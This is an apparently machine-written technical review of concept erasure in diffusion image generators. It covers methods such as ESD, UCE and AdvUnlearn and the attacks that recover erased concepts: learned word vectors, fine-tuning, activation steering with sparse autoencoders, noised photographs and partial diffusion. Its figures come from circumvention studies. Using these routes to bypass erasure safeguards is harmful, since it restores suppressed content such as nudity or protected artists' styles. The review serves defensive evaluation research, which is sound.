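# Recovering erased concepts from image generators through images, starting noise and latent inputs

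## How a diffusion model makes an image and how a concept is erased from it

Concept erasure means editing a trained image generator so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as a painter's style, a kind of object, a particular person or sexual content. The generators are text-to-image diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it step by step into a picture that fits a written prompt. Most erasure methods change how the model responds to that prompt. To erase churches, for example, their designers train the model to respond differently to the word "church", then test it with that word and similar phrases. But the same model usually also accepts photographs, masks, numerical features taken from other images and a choice of starting noise. A model that no longer draws churches from a written prompt may behave quite differently when the concept comes in through one of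 these other inputs.

Concept erasure addresses the difficulty of keeping unwanted content out of open models. Stable Diffusion, which much of this research uses, was first released with a filter that censored explicit images, but anyone who had the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, the developers removed explicit pictures from the training data and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. This reduced nudity in the output but did not eliminate it. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The paper proposes a method that takes less computation, which is to train the unwanted concept out of the finished model's weights using only the concept's name and 1,000 short training steps.

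### The autoencoder and the latent

Stable Diffusion has a text encoder, a denoiser and an autoencoder. It follows the design described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

The autoencoder's encoder compresses a picture into a much smaller array of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder expands a latent back into a picture. In the text-to-image model that Rombach and colleagues trained, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) becomes a latent of 32 by 32 by 4 (4,096 numbers). Generation takes place entirely in that smaller space, which keeps the computation manageable.

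Developers train the autoencoder once, separately, and it takes no prompt. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods by the component they change, and the autoencoder is not one of them. So a model with churches erased can still compress a photograph of a church and restore it almost unchanged, which matters for any test that starts from an image.

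### Adding noise and taking it away

Training starts by spoiling pictures. Take a clean latent z_0, draw an array ε of the same size from a standard Gaussian, and mix the two:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The subscript t counts steps, often up to 1,000, and ᾱ_t is a preset number that falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. When ᾱ_t is 0.81, the mixture has 0.9 parts picture to about 0.44 parts noise, and a viewer would still recognise the church. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, the mixture has 0.1 parts picture to 0.995 parts noise. Almost nothing of the picture remains by the last step, so generation can begin from pure Gaussian noise, called the starting noise.

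The denoiser receives the noisy latent z_t, the step number t and the encoded prompt c, and predicts the added noise ε. Training reduces the squared difference between ε and the prediction ε_θ(z_t, t, c). A network that does this well for noisy pictures of churches must encode a good deal about how churches look. That information is the model's visual knowledge of the concept, and it is stored in the denoiser's weights regardless of which word or other input activates it.

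Generation runs the other way. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, worked out a sampler, DDIM, that takes each step in two moves. It first uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean latent:

ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)) / √ᾱ_t

Then it mixes the estimate with the same predicted noise again, at the next lower noise level:

z_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) · ε_θ(z_t, t, c)

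Repeating this down to t = 0 gives a clean latent, which the decoder turns into a picture. Earlier samplers added fresh random noise at every step. The deterministic version of DDIM adds none, so the starting noise determines the picture for a given model, prompt and number of steps. Song and colleagues found that the same starting noise gives pictures with similar high-level features even when the number of steps changes. The sampler was also 10 to 50 times faster than its predecessor at comparable quality. Researchers can also run it approximately in reverse, from a given picture to starting noise that reproduces it, which they call inversion.

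### Guidance

A denoiser that merely takes the prompt into account tends to follow it loosely. The standard remedy comes from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training they blanked out the condition for a random share of the examples, so that one network learned to predict noise both with a description and without one. At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

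ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + α · [ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is the null text, or empty prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a weight w, where α = 1 + w.) The term in brackets is the change the prompt makes to the prediction. When α is above 1, the sampler moves further in that direction than the prompted prediction alone would take it, so the images match the prompt more closely but vary somewhat less. When α is 0, the prompt has no effect, and the image depends on the starting noise and the model's weights.

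An ordinary guided run computes the null-text prediction at every step, and if the user leaves the prompt empty, the image comes from that prediction alone. The prediction is easy to overlook because users don't request it directly.

### Where the words enter

The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). In Stable Diffusion this encoder usually comes from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The vectors reach the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute

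softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the half-finished picture, one for each position. Two learned matrices, W_K and W_V, convert each prompt token's vector into a key and a value, which make up K and V. The length of the query and key vectors is d. The model compares each position's query with all the keys and gives that position a mixture of the values, weighted towards the tokens that match best. If the prompt contains "church", that token's value can get a large weight at the positions where a steeple is forming.

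The rest of the denoiser receives no text directly. Its convolutions combine neighbouring positions, and its self-attention layers use the same formula as above but take queries, keys and values from the picture, so that one part of the image can adjust to another. The text still affects these layers indirectly, because the features they process have passed through cross-attention earlier in the network.

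Gandikota and colleagues illustrated the different roles of cross-attention and self-attention with two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention's contribution to the car depended on the word, while self-attention contributed to the car's features in both pictures. The heatmaps covered only one pair of images and one block of the network, so they show the mechanism more than they measure it. The example explains why erasing a word's effect and erasing an appearance could be separate tasks.

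Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace this kind of denoiser, a U-Net, with a transformer that puts text and image tokens in one sequence, where each token can attend to all the others. This joint attention largely removes the distinction between layers that use text and layers that process only the image. Researchers have begun to adapt erasure to newer models. *FlowErase-RL* (2026), for instance, addresses erasure in flow-matching generators, which are closely related to diffusion models, and includes the 2023 method of Gandikota and colleagues among its baselines.

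### What a user can feed the model

Besides the prompt, a person running a diffusion model can supply at least five other things.

| Input | How it enters | Who can usually supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Text encoder, then cross-attention | Anyone, including users of a hosted service |
| Starting noise | As the latent at the first step | Some services accept a seed number; supplying the array itself generally takes a local copy |
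| Starting picture | The encoder makes a latent, the noising formula adds noise up to some middle step, and generation continues from there | Users of many services |
| Mask | Marks the region to redraw; the rest of the picture stays as context | Users of many services |
| Image features | Extra attention layers attached to the denoiser | Users of some services; anyone with the weights can attach such layers |
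| Structural maps (edges, depth, pose) | A side network or extra input channels | Users of some services; anyone with the weights |

The inputs differ a lot in how much of the concept they contain. A lightly noised photograph of a church still shows most of the church, and an edge map shows its outline. A seed number contains no information about churches because it only selects one random draw among many, but someone who can write the noise array directly may choose its values for a purpose.

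Image features can steer the denoiser much as a prompt does, but through their own matrices. *AnyEdit* (2024), an image-editing project, adds a second cross-attention layer beside each existing one, computes its keys and values from a picture, and sums the two layers' outputs. Masks enter with the noisy latent instead. The inpainting model of Rombach and colleagues, which fills in missing regions, stacks its condition onto the latent as extra channels, so convolutions process it from the first layer.

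Hosted services differ in which inputs they accept, and this changes often. A firmer distinction is between black-box access, where a person can only send inputs and look at the results, and white-box access, where the person has the weights. Everyone has white-box access to a model whose weights are openly released. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change in any input would alter the denoiser's prediction, and use this to search for an input that has the effect they want.

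Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, defined a white-box threat model in which the attacker has the weights, knows the erasure method, and has some example pictures and moderate computing power, but may not change the weights. They added the last condition because an attacker who could retrain the model on pictures of the concept would teach it the concept again, and success would then be little evidence of what the erasure had left behind.

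### How the erasure methods work

Kim and Qi divide concept erasure methods into fine-tuning, closed-form editing and interventions while the model runs. These interventions don't change the model's weights, so anyone with a local copy can remove them. The methods below all change the weights.

**Retraining against a prompt.** ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the base model, here ε_0, and trains the edited copy to meet a new target whenever the prompt c names the concept:

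ε_θ(z_t, t, c) ← ε_0(z_t, t, ∅) − η · [ε_0(z_t, t, c) − ε_0(z_t, t, ∅)]

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. Guidance adds the bracketed term, which points towards churches, and ESD trains the model to subtract it, with η setting the strength. Training needs no photographs because the base model's own predictions supply the training signal.

ESD has two versions: ESD-x, which tunes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which tunes only the others. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it when the prompt named him and barely affected other artists' styles, while ESD-u also removed some of Van Gogh's style from many other artists' work. For nudity they preferred ESD-u, because many of the test prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it. *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024) reports the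 same advantage for tuning the layers outside cross-attention.

Ablating Concepts replaces the unwanted concept with a broader one, called the anchor. It trains the model's prediction for the unwanted prompt to match the base model's prediction for the anchor prompt, so that "church" might come to produce what "building" produces.

**Closed-form edits of cross-attention.** These methods calculate new matrices W_K and W_V directly, without a long training run. Each erased word has a vector c_i, and the editor chooses the output v_i that it should yield from now on, typically the output that belonged to some harmless word. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023), the paper that introduced UCE, gives the solution for the simplest case, in which the editor lists no particular concepts to protect:

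W = (Σ v_i c_iᵀ + λ W_old) · (Σ c_i c_iᵀ + λ I)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, and λ sets how strongly the new matrix is kept close to the old one. With one erased word, the new output for that word is a weighted average of v and the old output, closer to v when λ is small, and the output for any vector at right angles to c is unchanged. Real word vectors overlap, though, so an edit also changes the outputs for neighbouring words. UCE adds a list of concepts whose outputs should not change.

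MACE trains a small add-on (a LoRA adapter) for each concept, then fuses the add-ons into the model in closed form. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes it as able to erase up to 100 concepts at once but computationally expensive. RECE repeats the closed-form edit. According to *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), it alternates between editing the model and deriving a new adversarial embedding, which becomes a target of the next edit.

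**Wider changes to the weights.** SalUn uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the concept and updates only those, wherever they are in the denoiser. Scissorhands also looks for the most influential weights, but resets them and then retrains the model to recover its other abilities. EraseDiff trains the denoiser to make wrong predictions on examples of the unwanted concept while preserving its performance on the remaining data. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes all three as general frameworks for machine unlearning, the wider effort to make trained models forget, and notes that they were proposed for concept erasure in parallel with the more specialised methods.

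**Adversarial training on text.** These methods respond to attacks like the one by Pham and colleagues, who learned new word vectors to stand in for the erased name. Across ten everyday objects, ESD models produced the right object in 0.2 percent of images when the prompt used its name and in 60.1 percent when the prompt used the learned vector. The attack worked to some extent on all seven methods they tested.

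*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which repeatedly searches for an altered prompt that brings the concept back from the current model, then trains the model against that prompt. Adding only this loop to ESD lowered the success rate of adversarial prompts for nudity from 73.24 to 43.48 percent, but it also worsened ordinary images. Their FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), rose from 18.18 to 26.48. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a set of harmless prompts and trained the model to keep its predictions for them close to the original. They also trained the text encoder instead of the denoiser, which improved both robustness and image quality. The trained encoder can be plugged into other diffusion models. Because this version changes only the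 text encoder, it leaves the base model's denoiser, including its visual knowledge, unchanged.

STEREO first searches for a varied set of embeddings that still make the model generate the concept. It then erases the concept once against the whole set, using an anchor concept to limit the damage to other concepts.

### How researchers score an erasure

Inspecting thousands of images by eye for every method is impractical, so researchers use a classifier to measure the share of generated images that contain the erased concept. When the inputs come from an attack, this share is called the attack success rate. Successful erasure should keep it low.

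The classifier depends on the concept. For objects, Pham and colleagues generated 500 images and counted how many had the correct label as the top prediction of ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. They used NudeNet for nudity and a celebrity detector for two actors. For artistic style, they instead asked 50 participants to rate on a five-point scale whether a picture matched an artist's real work.

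These percentages are misleading without the base model's score for comparison. The following figures from Pham and colleagues show the share of images the classifier labelled correctly (a tench is a freshwater fish).

| Object | Base model | ESD, object's name | ESD, learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 79.6% | 0.8% | 87.4% |
| Parachute | 96.2% | 0.0% | 94.2% |
| Tench | 79.6% | 0.3% | 59.7% |
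| Cassette player | 6.4% | 0.2% | 6.2% |

The unedited base model scores only 6.4 percent on cassette players, against at least 68.6 percent on each of the other nine objects in the test. Stable Diffusion may draw cassette players badly, or ResNet-50 may classify them under a similar label such as "tape player"; the score alone doesn't show which. Even with no edit, 6.4 percent would look like better erasure than the 10.0 percent that UCE achieved on churches.

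A low attack success rate can also understate how much of a concept the attack recovers. For cassette players, a rate of 6.2 percent is close to the base model's own success rate before the erasure.

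## What text-based erasure changes in the denoiser and what it leaves

When an edited model stops drawing churches for the prompt "a photo of a church", the edit may have only broken the link between the word and the picture. The word "church" then steers the denoiser toward a different image, but the weights still encode steeples and arched windows. Or the edit may have removed the visual knowledge itself, in which case no word, photograph or starting noise will get the model to draw a church from what its weights encode.

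Ordinary prompts can't show whether a model has lost a concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a random string of letters. If a prompt for the erased concept produces a coherent picture of something else, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has lost the concept.

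### Two models of erasure

Lu and colleagues propose two models of how an erasure can work, guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule helps to separate them. For an image x and a prompt c,

P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is the probability that the model produces the image with no prompt, and P(c | x) measures how well the prompt fits the image. Guidance-based avoidance changes P(c | x), the term guidance acts through, so the prompt steers the model away from churches while P(x) stays roughly the same. Destruction-based removal lowers P(x) for images of churches and leaves the guidance intact.

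The two kinds of erasure should produce different substitutes. If the word still steers the model towards churches but the model can no longer draw them, it should draw something similar, and much the same thing each time. If the word has lost its direction, which is avoidance, the pictures should vary. Lu and colleagues looked for this difference by erasing concepts in progressively stronger steps. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the concept less likely, tended to converge on one substitute. So did Task Vector, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily and then shifts the original weights the opposite way. ESD-x and ESD-u gave more varied pictures. This test is imperfect because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, as one would expect from an edit that sends every mention of an artist to the single word "art". From all their tests,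 Lu and colleagues concluded that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

### What ESD constrains

The derivation of ESD starts from destruction-based removal and ends in avoidance. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution they want the edited model to have:

P_θ(x) ∝ P_0(x) / P_0(c | x)^η

Here P_0 is the base model's distribution and η sets the strength. An image that fits the description "church" has a high P_0(c | x), so dividing by it makes the image rarer, whatever the prompt. To get a training target, they substitute P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x), take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x. P(c) does not depend on x and drops out:

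∇log P_θ(x) = ∇log P_0(x) − η · [∇log P_0(x | c) − ∇log P_0(x)]

At a given noise level, a denoiser's prediction is proportional to the negative of such a gradient, and the factor is the same for every term. Replacing the gradients with predictions turns the right-hand side into ESD's training target, ε_0(z_t, t, ∅) − η · Δ, where Δ = ε_0(z_t, t, c) − ε_0(z_t, t, ∅).

The left-hand side of the derivation describes everything the model generates, but in the training rule Gandikota and colleagues replace it with ε_θ(z_t, t, c), the prediction under the erased prompt only.

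The consequences are easiest to see in an ideal case. Suppose that training reaches the target exactly and leaves the null-text prediction unchanged. Guidance of strength α then gives

ε̃ = ε_0(z_t, t, ∅) − α · η · Δ

With α = 7.5, a common setting, and η = 1, the word "church" pushes the picture away from churches by 7.5 times Δ. With an empty prompt, the Δ term drops out and the sampler uses ε_0(z_t, t, ∅), as the base model does. Starting noise that produces a church in the base model with an empty prompt would therefore produce the same church in the erased model.

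Real training won't leave the null-text prediction exactly the same. ESD's loss has no term for that prediction, so it doesn't push the prediction away from churches or hold it in place, and the prediction can drift as the weights change. Xiang and colleagues run their inversion test under null text, so it probes this unconstrained prediction.

ESD's training also has a gap for latents that already contain a church. ESD gets its training latents by running the model being edited with the concept's prompt and stopping partway through denoising. Early in training, these latents contain half-formed churches, but fewer of them do as the erasure takes hold, so the model rarely trains on such latents later.

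The target also barely steers away from the concept on such latents. Δ is proportional to the gradient of log P_0(c | z_t), which measures how much a small change to the latent would make it fit the word better. If the latent already clearly shows a church, hardly any change would improve the fit, so Δ is close to zero. The target is then almost the same as the base model's null-text prediction, which restores the church. A model that met ESD's objective perfectly could therefore finish a nearly complete church even with "church" in the prompt. This follows from the objective, but noise predictions only approximate these gradients, so it still needs to be measured in actual models.

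### What UCE constrains

UCE's calculation involves only text vectors. For each key and value matrix W in the cross-attention layers, the simplest version minimises

Σ ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

where c_i is the vector of an erased word and v_i its new output. With a single erased word c, the closed-form solution gives any other text vector e the output

W e = W_old e + (v − W_old c) · (cᵀe) / (λ + cᵀc)

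The last term is the side effect. It moves every output in the same direction, v − W_old c, by an amount that depends on the overlap cᵀe. When λ is small and the overlap is 30 percent of cᵀc, the output for e changes by about 30 percent as much as the output for the erased word.

The empty prompt also produces vectors, because the text encoder adds tokens that mark where a prompt begins and ends. These vectors pass through the same matrices, so UCE alters the null-text prediction to the extent that they overlap with the erased word's vectors. Adding the empty prompt to the list of protected concepts could limit this change.

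The objective contains no latents, and the edit leaves the queries, self-attention layers and convolutions unchanged. If a latent already shows a church and the prompt is empty, the erased model differs from the base model only through any change the edit made to the empty prompt's keys and values.

UCE also lacks ESD's push away from the concept. For styles, *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* substitutes a broader word such as "art". For nudity, it substitutes the output of the empty prompt, so the word has roughly the same effect as no word and guidance has little to amplify.

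### Does visual knowledge survive?

These derivations suggest an argument that text-based erasure leaves visual knowledge in place:

1. The erasure loss acts only on the model's responses to the concept's text.
2. The denoiser draws on the same visual knowledge for all prompts, including the empty one.
3. So the model's visual knowledge of the concept survives.

The claim about the loss is correct for ESD and UCE, and also for RECE and STEREO, because their adversarial vectors still act through text. It is wrong for EraseDiff, which trains on examples of the concept, and doubtful for gradient ascent, which is meant to lower the concept's likelihood.

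There is good evidence that prompts share visual knowledge. One network handles every prompt, and Pham and colleagues got erased models to draw churches and parachutes with a learned word vector, which is too small to hold much of a picture. ESD-u's erasure of Van Gogh also spread to other artists' pictures, which suggests that the prompts for those pictures relied on some of the same weights.

However, that last result also weakens the argument, because if prompts share weights, training under one prompt can damage what the others use. The conclusion therefore also depends on the damage staying small outside the erased prompt, and the amount of damage varies a good deal between methods. Lu and colleagues measured how often a classifier still recognised unrelated concepts after an erasure. The figure was 75.0 percent for UCE, 71.3 for ESD-x and 70.4 for ESD-u, but 60.4 for Task Vector, 52.8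 for STEREO and 52.2 for gradient ascent.

Many small edits can also degrade image quality when combined. The UCE paper reports that erasing 100 artists worsened FID only slightly, from 14.49 to 15.09, but erasing 500 worsened it to 72.40.

Damage to unrelated concepts shows that an edit changed shared weights, but it doesn't prove that the target concept is gone. Testing that would require comparing the base and erased models' null-text predictions on noisy pictures of the target, or using some other input that avoids the target's name.

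The argument fits AdvUnlearn's text-encoder version best. It also fits UCE, MACE and ESD-x fairly well because they change only cross-attention, although the value matrices there may hold some of a concept's appearance.

ESD-u is harder to classify because its loss depends on the prompt, but it changes layers that respond to every prompt. Lu and colleagues still class it as an avoidance method because of how it behaves. A learned word vector brought the concept back in 31.8 percent of ESD-u's images, compared with 65.9 percent for ESD-x and 71.2 percent for UCE.

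The argument supports few conclusions about SalUn, Scissorhands, EraseDiff, Task Vector or gradient ascent, which may change any part of the denoiser. Gradient ascent held the learned vector to 0.6 percent. The methods also don't all fit neatly into one of two groups. Lu and colleagues found that Task Vector, STEREO and MACE behaved differently when the model received part of a picture than when it received optimised text.

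### Retraining an erased model

One way to test whether a model still holds an erased concept is to see how quickly fine-tuning brings the concept back. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) erased ten objects and five artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and with UCE, then briefly fine-tuned the erased models in two ways.

One of these was DreamBooth, a standard technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few pictures, which they ran for 500 steps. The other reversed ESD's guidance. With c* as a related but broader prompt ("a photo of a building" for churches), it trained the model for about 200 steps towards

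ε(z_t, t, c*) + γ · [ε(z_t, t, c) − ε(z_t, t, ∅)]

where γ sets the strength. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The averages cover all ten objects.

| Object | Base model | ESD | ESD, reversed guidance | ESD, DreamBooth | UCE | UCE, reversed guidance | UCE, DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 77.0 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 40.5 | 25.0 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
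| Parachute | 93.0 | 0.0 | 89.8 | 80.0 | 0.9 | 50.8 | 80.0 |
| Tench | 68.0 | 0.0 | 72.0 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 29.5 |
| Golf ball | 93.3 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 33.8 | 68.5 | 90.5 | 15.0 |
| Average | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

(The paper's text gives 59.03 percent for UCE after reversed guidance, but its ten entries average 48.80.)

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erasures suppressed the concepts without eliminating them. Fine-tuning with DreamBooth took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card for the cassette player, the case they timed. That speed is weak evidence for their conclusion, because DreamBooth is designed to teach models new subjects quickly from pictures. After DreamBooth, the ESD-erased model scored 0.971 for similarity to Caravaggio's style, compared with 0.226 for the base model. A model that had only recovered its old knowledge shouldn't score so far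 above the base model, so the training pictures probably account for a large part of the score.

Reversed guidance needs no pictures, but the erased model may still have relearned the concept from the predictions in the training target. The paper's notation doesn't settle whether the base model or the erased model supplied those predictions. The discussion refers to signals within the erased models, but after a successful ESD erasure, the erased model's own bracketed term would point away from churches, and training towards it should make the erasure stronger. The near-complete return to 76.7 percent is easier to explain if the base model supplied the target. In that case, the experiment can't separate what the erased model had kept from what it relearned from the base model's predictions. Liu and Zhang did not include a control that would help, such as the same fine-tuning on a model that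 had never been trained on the concept.

### Restoring a concept from inside the denoiser

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, changed the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, without changing the weights. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders only on activations from the base model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, at three places in the denoiser.

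To find cat features, they compared pairs of prompts such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with "dog". At each of the three places, they picked ten features that distinguished cats from dogs in the base model but did so much less after the erasure. They then took the base model's average cat-minus-dog values for these 30 features, converted them into a vector, and added it to the erased model's activations at every position and every step.

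The vector was the same for every prompt and seed, and it was tested on types of scene that were not used to build it. The control assigned the same values to randomly chosen features.

Shi and colleagues ran a base model and a version with cats erased by UCE on identical latents, steps and text. In the erased model, the typical selected feature kept 3 to 13 percent of its original cat-dog difference across the three places. The word "cat" still reached the denoiser but hardly activated these features any more.

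The audit covered 13 concepts and six methods, including SPEED, which edits only value matrices, and SDErasure, which here changed only cross-attention. Of the 78 combinations, 11 were excluded, mainly because the erasure had failed under ordinary prompts. The added vector succeeded in 40 of the remaining 67, meaning that it beat the random control by at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. The last three columns show the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the concept after the vector was added.

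| Method | Layers or matrices changed | Concepts restored | Cat | Fire hydrant | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | – | 100 | 100 | 47 |
| ESD-x | 64 cross-attention layers | 8 of 13 | 74 | 69 | 0 |
| ESD-u | 218 layers outside cross-attention | 5 of 13 | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| UCE | 32 key and value matrices | 9 of 13 | 76 | 92 | 0 |
| MACE | 32 key and value matrices | 7 of 12 | 62 | 56 | 0 |
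| SPEED | 16 value matrices | 4 of 6 | 72 | 100 | 0 |
| SDErasure | 64 cross-attention layers | 7 of 10 | 81 | 69 | 0 |

These figures are optimistic. Shi and colleagues ran every audit with two methods of choosing the three places, and the table reports the better result. Separately, the two methods gave 22 and 37 successes. Shi and colleagues also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call the whole comparison exploratory.

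ESD-x and ESD-u can be compared fairly because they share an objective and the audit tested both on the same 13 concepts. The vector restored fewer concepts under ESD-u. One possible explanation is that the layers outside cross-attention hold part of the visual knowledge and ESD-u damaged it. Another is that the vector, which came from the base model, may fit less well once those layers have changed.

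Failure to restore a concept does not prove that it was removed, either. After ESD-x erased Van Gogh's style, the added vector restored it in at most 12 percent of images, while a learned word vector restored it in all of them. Both methods failed on Monet's style, but a simpler vector, built without sparse autoencoders, produced it in 88 percent of images from the ESD-u model, though with only the brushwork and not the composition.

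The successes need a similar check. In some models with bicycles erased, repeated bicycle frames filled the picture and the person named in the prompt disappeared. Georges Seurat's style seemed to return in 94 percent of images under ESD-x, but the figure fell to 19 percent when the classifier could also choose the label "a pointillist painting".

Human raters gave clearer evidence for one case, cats erased by UCE. They recognised a cat in 12 of 20 images with the added vector, 10 of which also got the rest of the scene right, and in 2 of 20 with the random control. In a fresh test of the same erasure, with all settings fixed beforehand, the classifier found cats in 7 of 48 images, against none for the control and 21 for the base model. This 14.6-point gain over the control fell short of the audit's threshold. The effect was weaker still in a pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, which used a different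 method to erase English springers. Springers were detected in 11 of 48 images, against 8 for the control.

Shi and colleagues added a cat vector to an ESD-x model while prompting it for dogs. Cats appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 for the control, so the vector could produce a cat that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The largest uncertainty is how much of the cat came from the vector, so they leave open whether the erased model kept its knowledge of cats or built them from information in the vector.

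Still, the vector is identical at every position in the picture, so it can't specify where the ears and legs go. The erased model had to supply that arrangement, which may have come partly from surviving knowledge of cats and partly from dogs and other animals it could still draw.

In a side experiment, Shi and colleagues took a model with cats erased by UCE and encoded and decoded its activations with the sparse autoencoders, without adding the cat vector. Cats returned in 16 to 34 percent of images, depending on the dictionary. This is closer to evidence of retained knowledge, since nobody had selected or injected a cat feature. It isn't conclusive, because the autoencoders had learned their features from the base model as it drew cats and dogs, and may have pulled the erased model's activations back towards those features.

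## Regenerating an erased concept from a supplied picture or part of one

Many image services let a user upload a photograph and ask for a variation on it. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple method for this that adds noise to the picture and then removes it with an ordinary diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion, the sampler starts from the photograph's noised latent at some middle step instead of from pure noise. The technique needs no extra training, so it works on an erased model just as it does on the base model.

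If an erased model turns a noisy photograph of a church into a clean picture of a church, the church may have come from the model's weights or from the photograph. The amount of noise the user added mostly determines which is more likely.

### How much of the picture survives the noise

At ᾱ_t = 0.5, the picture and the noise both have a weight of √0.5 = 0.71. At ᾱ_t = 0.05, the picture's weight is √0.05 = 0.22 and the noise's is √0.95 = 0.97.

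These weights apply to each number in the latent separately, but a picture also has structure across neighbouring numbers. In a patch of sky or wall the picture's values are similar, while the noise varies at random, so averaging over the patch cancels much of the noise and little of the picture. Averaging over 4 numbers halves the noise, and averaging over 64 reduces it to an eighth. (This assumes a latent whose values spread about as widely as the noise.)

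At ᾱ_t = 0.5, a patch of 2 by 2 positions has 0.71 parts picture to 0.35 parts noise. Each position covers 8 by 8 pixels, so features about 16 pixels across still stand out. In a 512-pixel photograph of a church, these include the layout, the colours, the tower and most of the windows. The model has to redraw the texture of the stone, but a viewer would probably recognise the same building.

At ᾱ_t = 0.05, the same small patch has 0.22 parts picture to 0.49 parts noise. The picture clearly outweighs the noise only in patches of about 8 by 8 positions, or 64 by 64 pixels, where the noise falls to 0.12. The noised picture still shows a dark mass with a taller part at one end and a bright area above it. The building can no longer be identified, because the same shapes would suit a castle or a barn with a silo.

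The denoiser's predictions also matter more as the noise increases. Putting the noising formula into DDIM's estimate of the clean latent gives

ẑ_0 − z_0 = √((1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t) · (ε − ε_θ)

The factor in front is 1 at ᾱ_t = 0.5 and 4.4 at ᾱ_t = 0.05. The same erasure-induced change in the noise prediction therefore moves the estimate of the clean picture more than four times as far at the higher noise level.

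If a model restores a church from a lightly noised photograph (ᾱ_t = 0.5), that is weak evidence of visual knowledge, because a model that could render only stone, sky and straight edges could clean up the photograph well enough for a classifier to label it a church. Restoring a church at high noise (ᾱ_t = 0.05) is better evidence, since several kinds of building would fit what remains of the photograph. Failure is more informative at low noise, where it probably means the model is considerably damaged. At high noise, it may only mean that the prompt steered the model toward something else.

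The kind of picture matters too. Meng and colleagues also turned rough paintings made of coloured strokes into realistic images. A few strokes in the shape of a church contain no masonry or window tracery to copy, so realistic detail in the result must come from the model.

### Finishing a picture that the base model began

In *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024), Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues argued early on that erasure methods conceal concepts by detaching them from their prompts. They tested this with partial diffusion, in which the base model starts generating an image of the concept from a prompt, and the erased model takes over with the same prompt after a chosen share of the steps. The test doesn't require a photograph.

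In one example, the base model ran the first quarter of the denoising steps for Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, and an ESD-x model with Van Gogh's style erased ran the rest and produced a recognisable version. A model edited with Ablating Concepts likewise finished a dragon in the style of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. In a third example, a model with nudity erased by another method did not regenerate it.

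On Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, ᾱ_t is about 0.06 after a quarter of the steps, close to the high-noise case above. The erased models therefore received little more than a layout and some colours, although the layout of a painting as famous as *Starry Night* is distinctive on its own.

The scores that accompany these examples are harder to interpret. RespAI Lab's project page, *unlearning or concealment*, lists a Concept Retrieval Score, which is meant to measure how similar the erased model's latents are to the base model's. The score is between 0.00 and 0.04 for the harmless erased concepts and between 0.96 and 0.99 for concepts the models were supposed to keep. Taken at face value, these scores suggest that the erased concepts did not come back.

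The page also gives the distance between the partly diffused images and those from each model alone. For seven harmless prompts naming erased concepts, the images were closer to the base model's for two (R2D2 and Grumpy Cat) and closer to the erased model's for the other five. The distances are averaged over early and late handovers, so they don't rule out strong recovery at some of them. The examples show that recovery can happen, but the distances don't establish how often.

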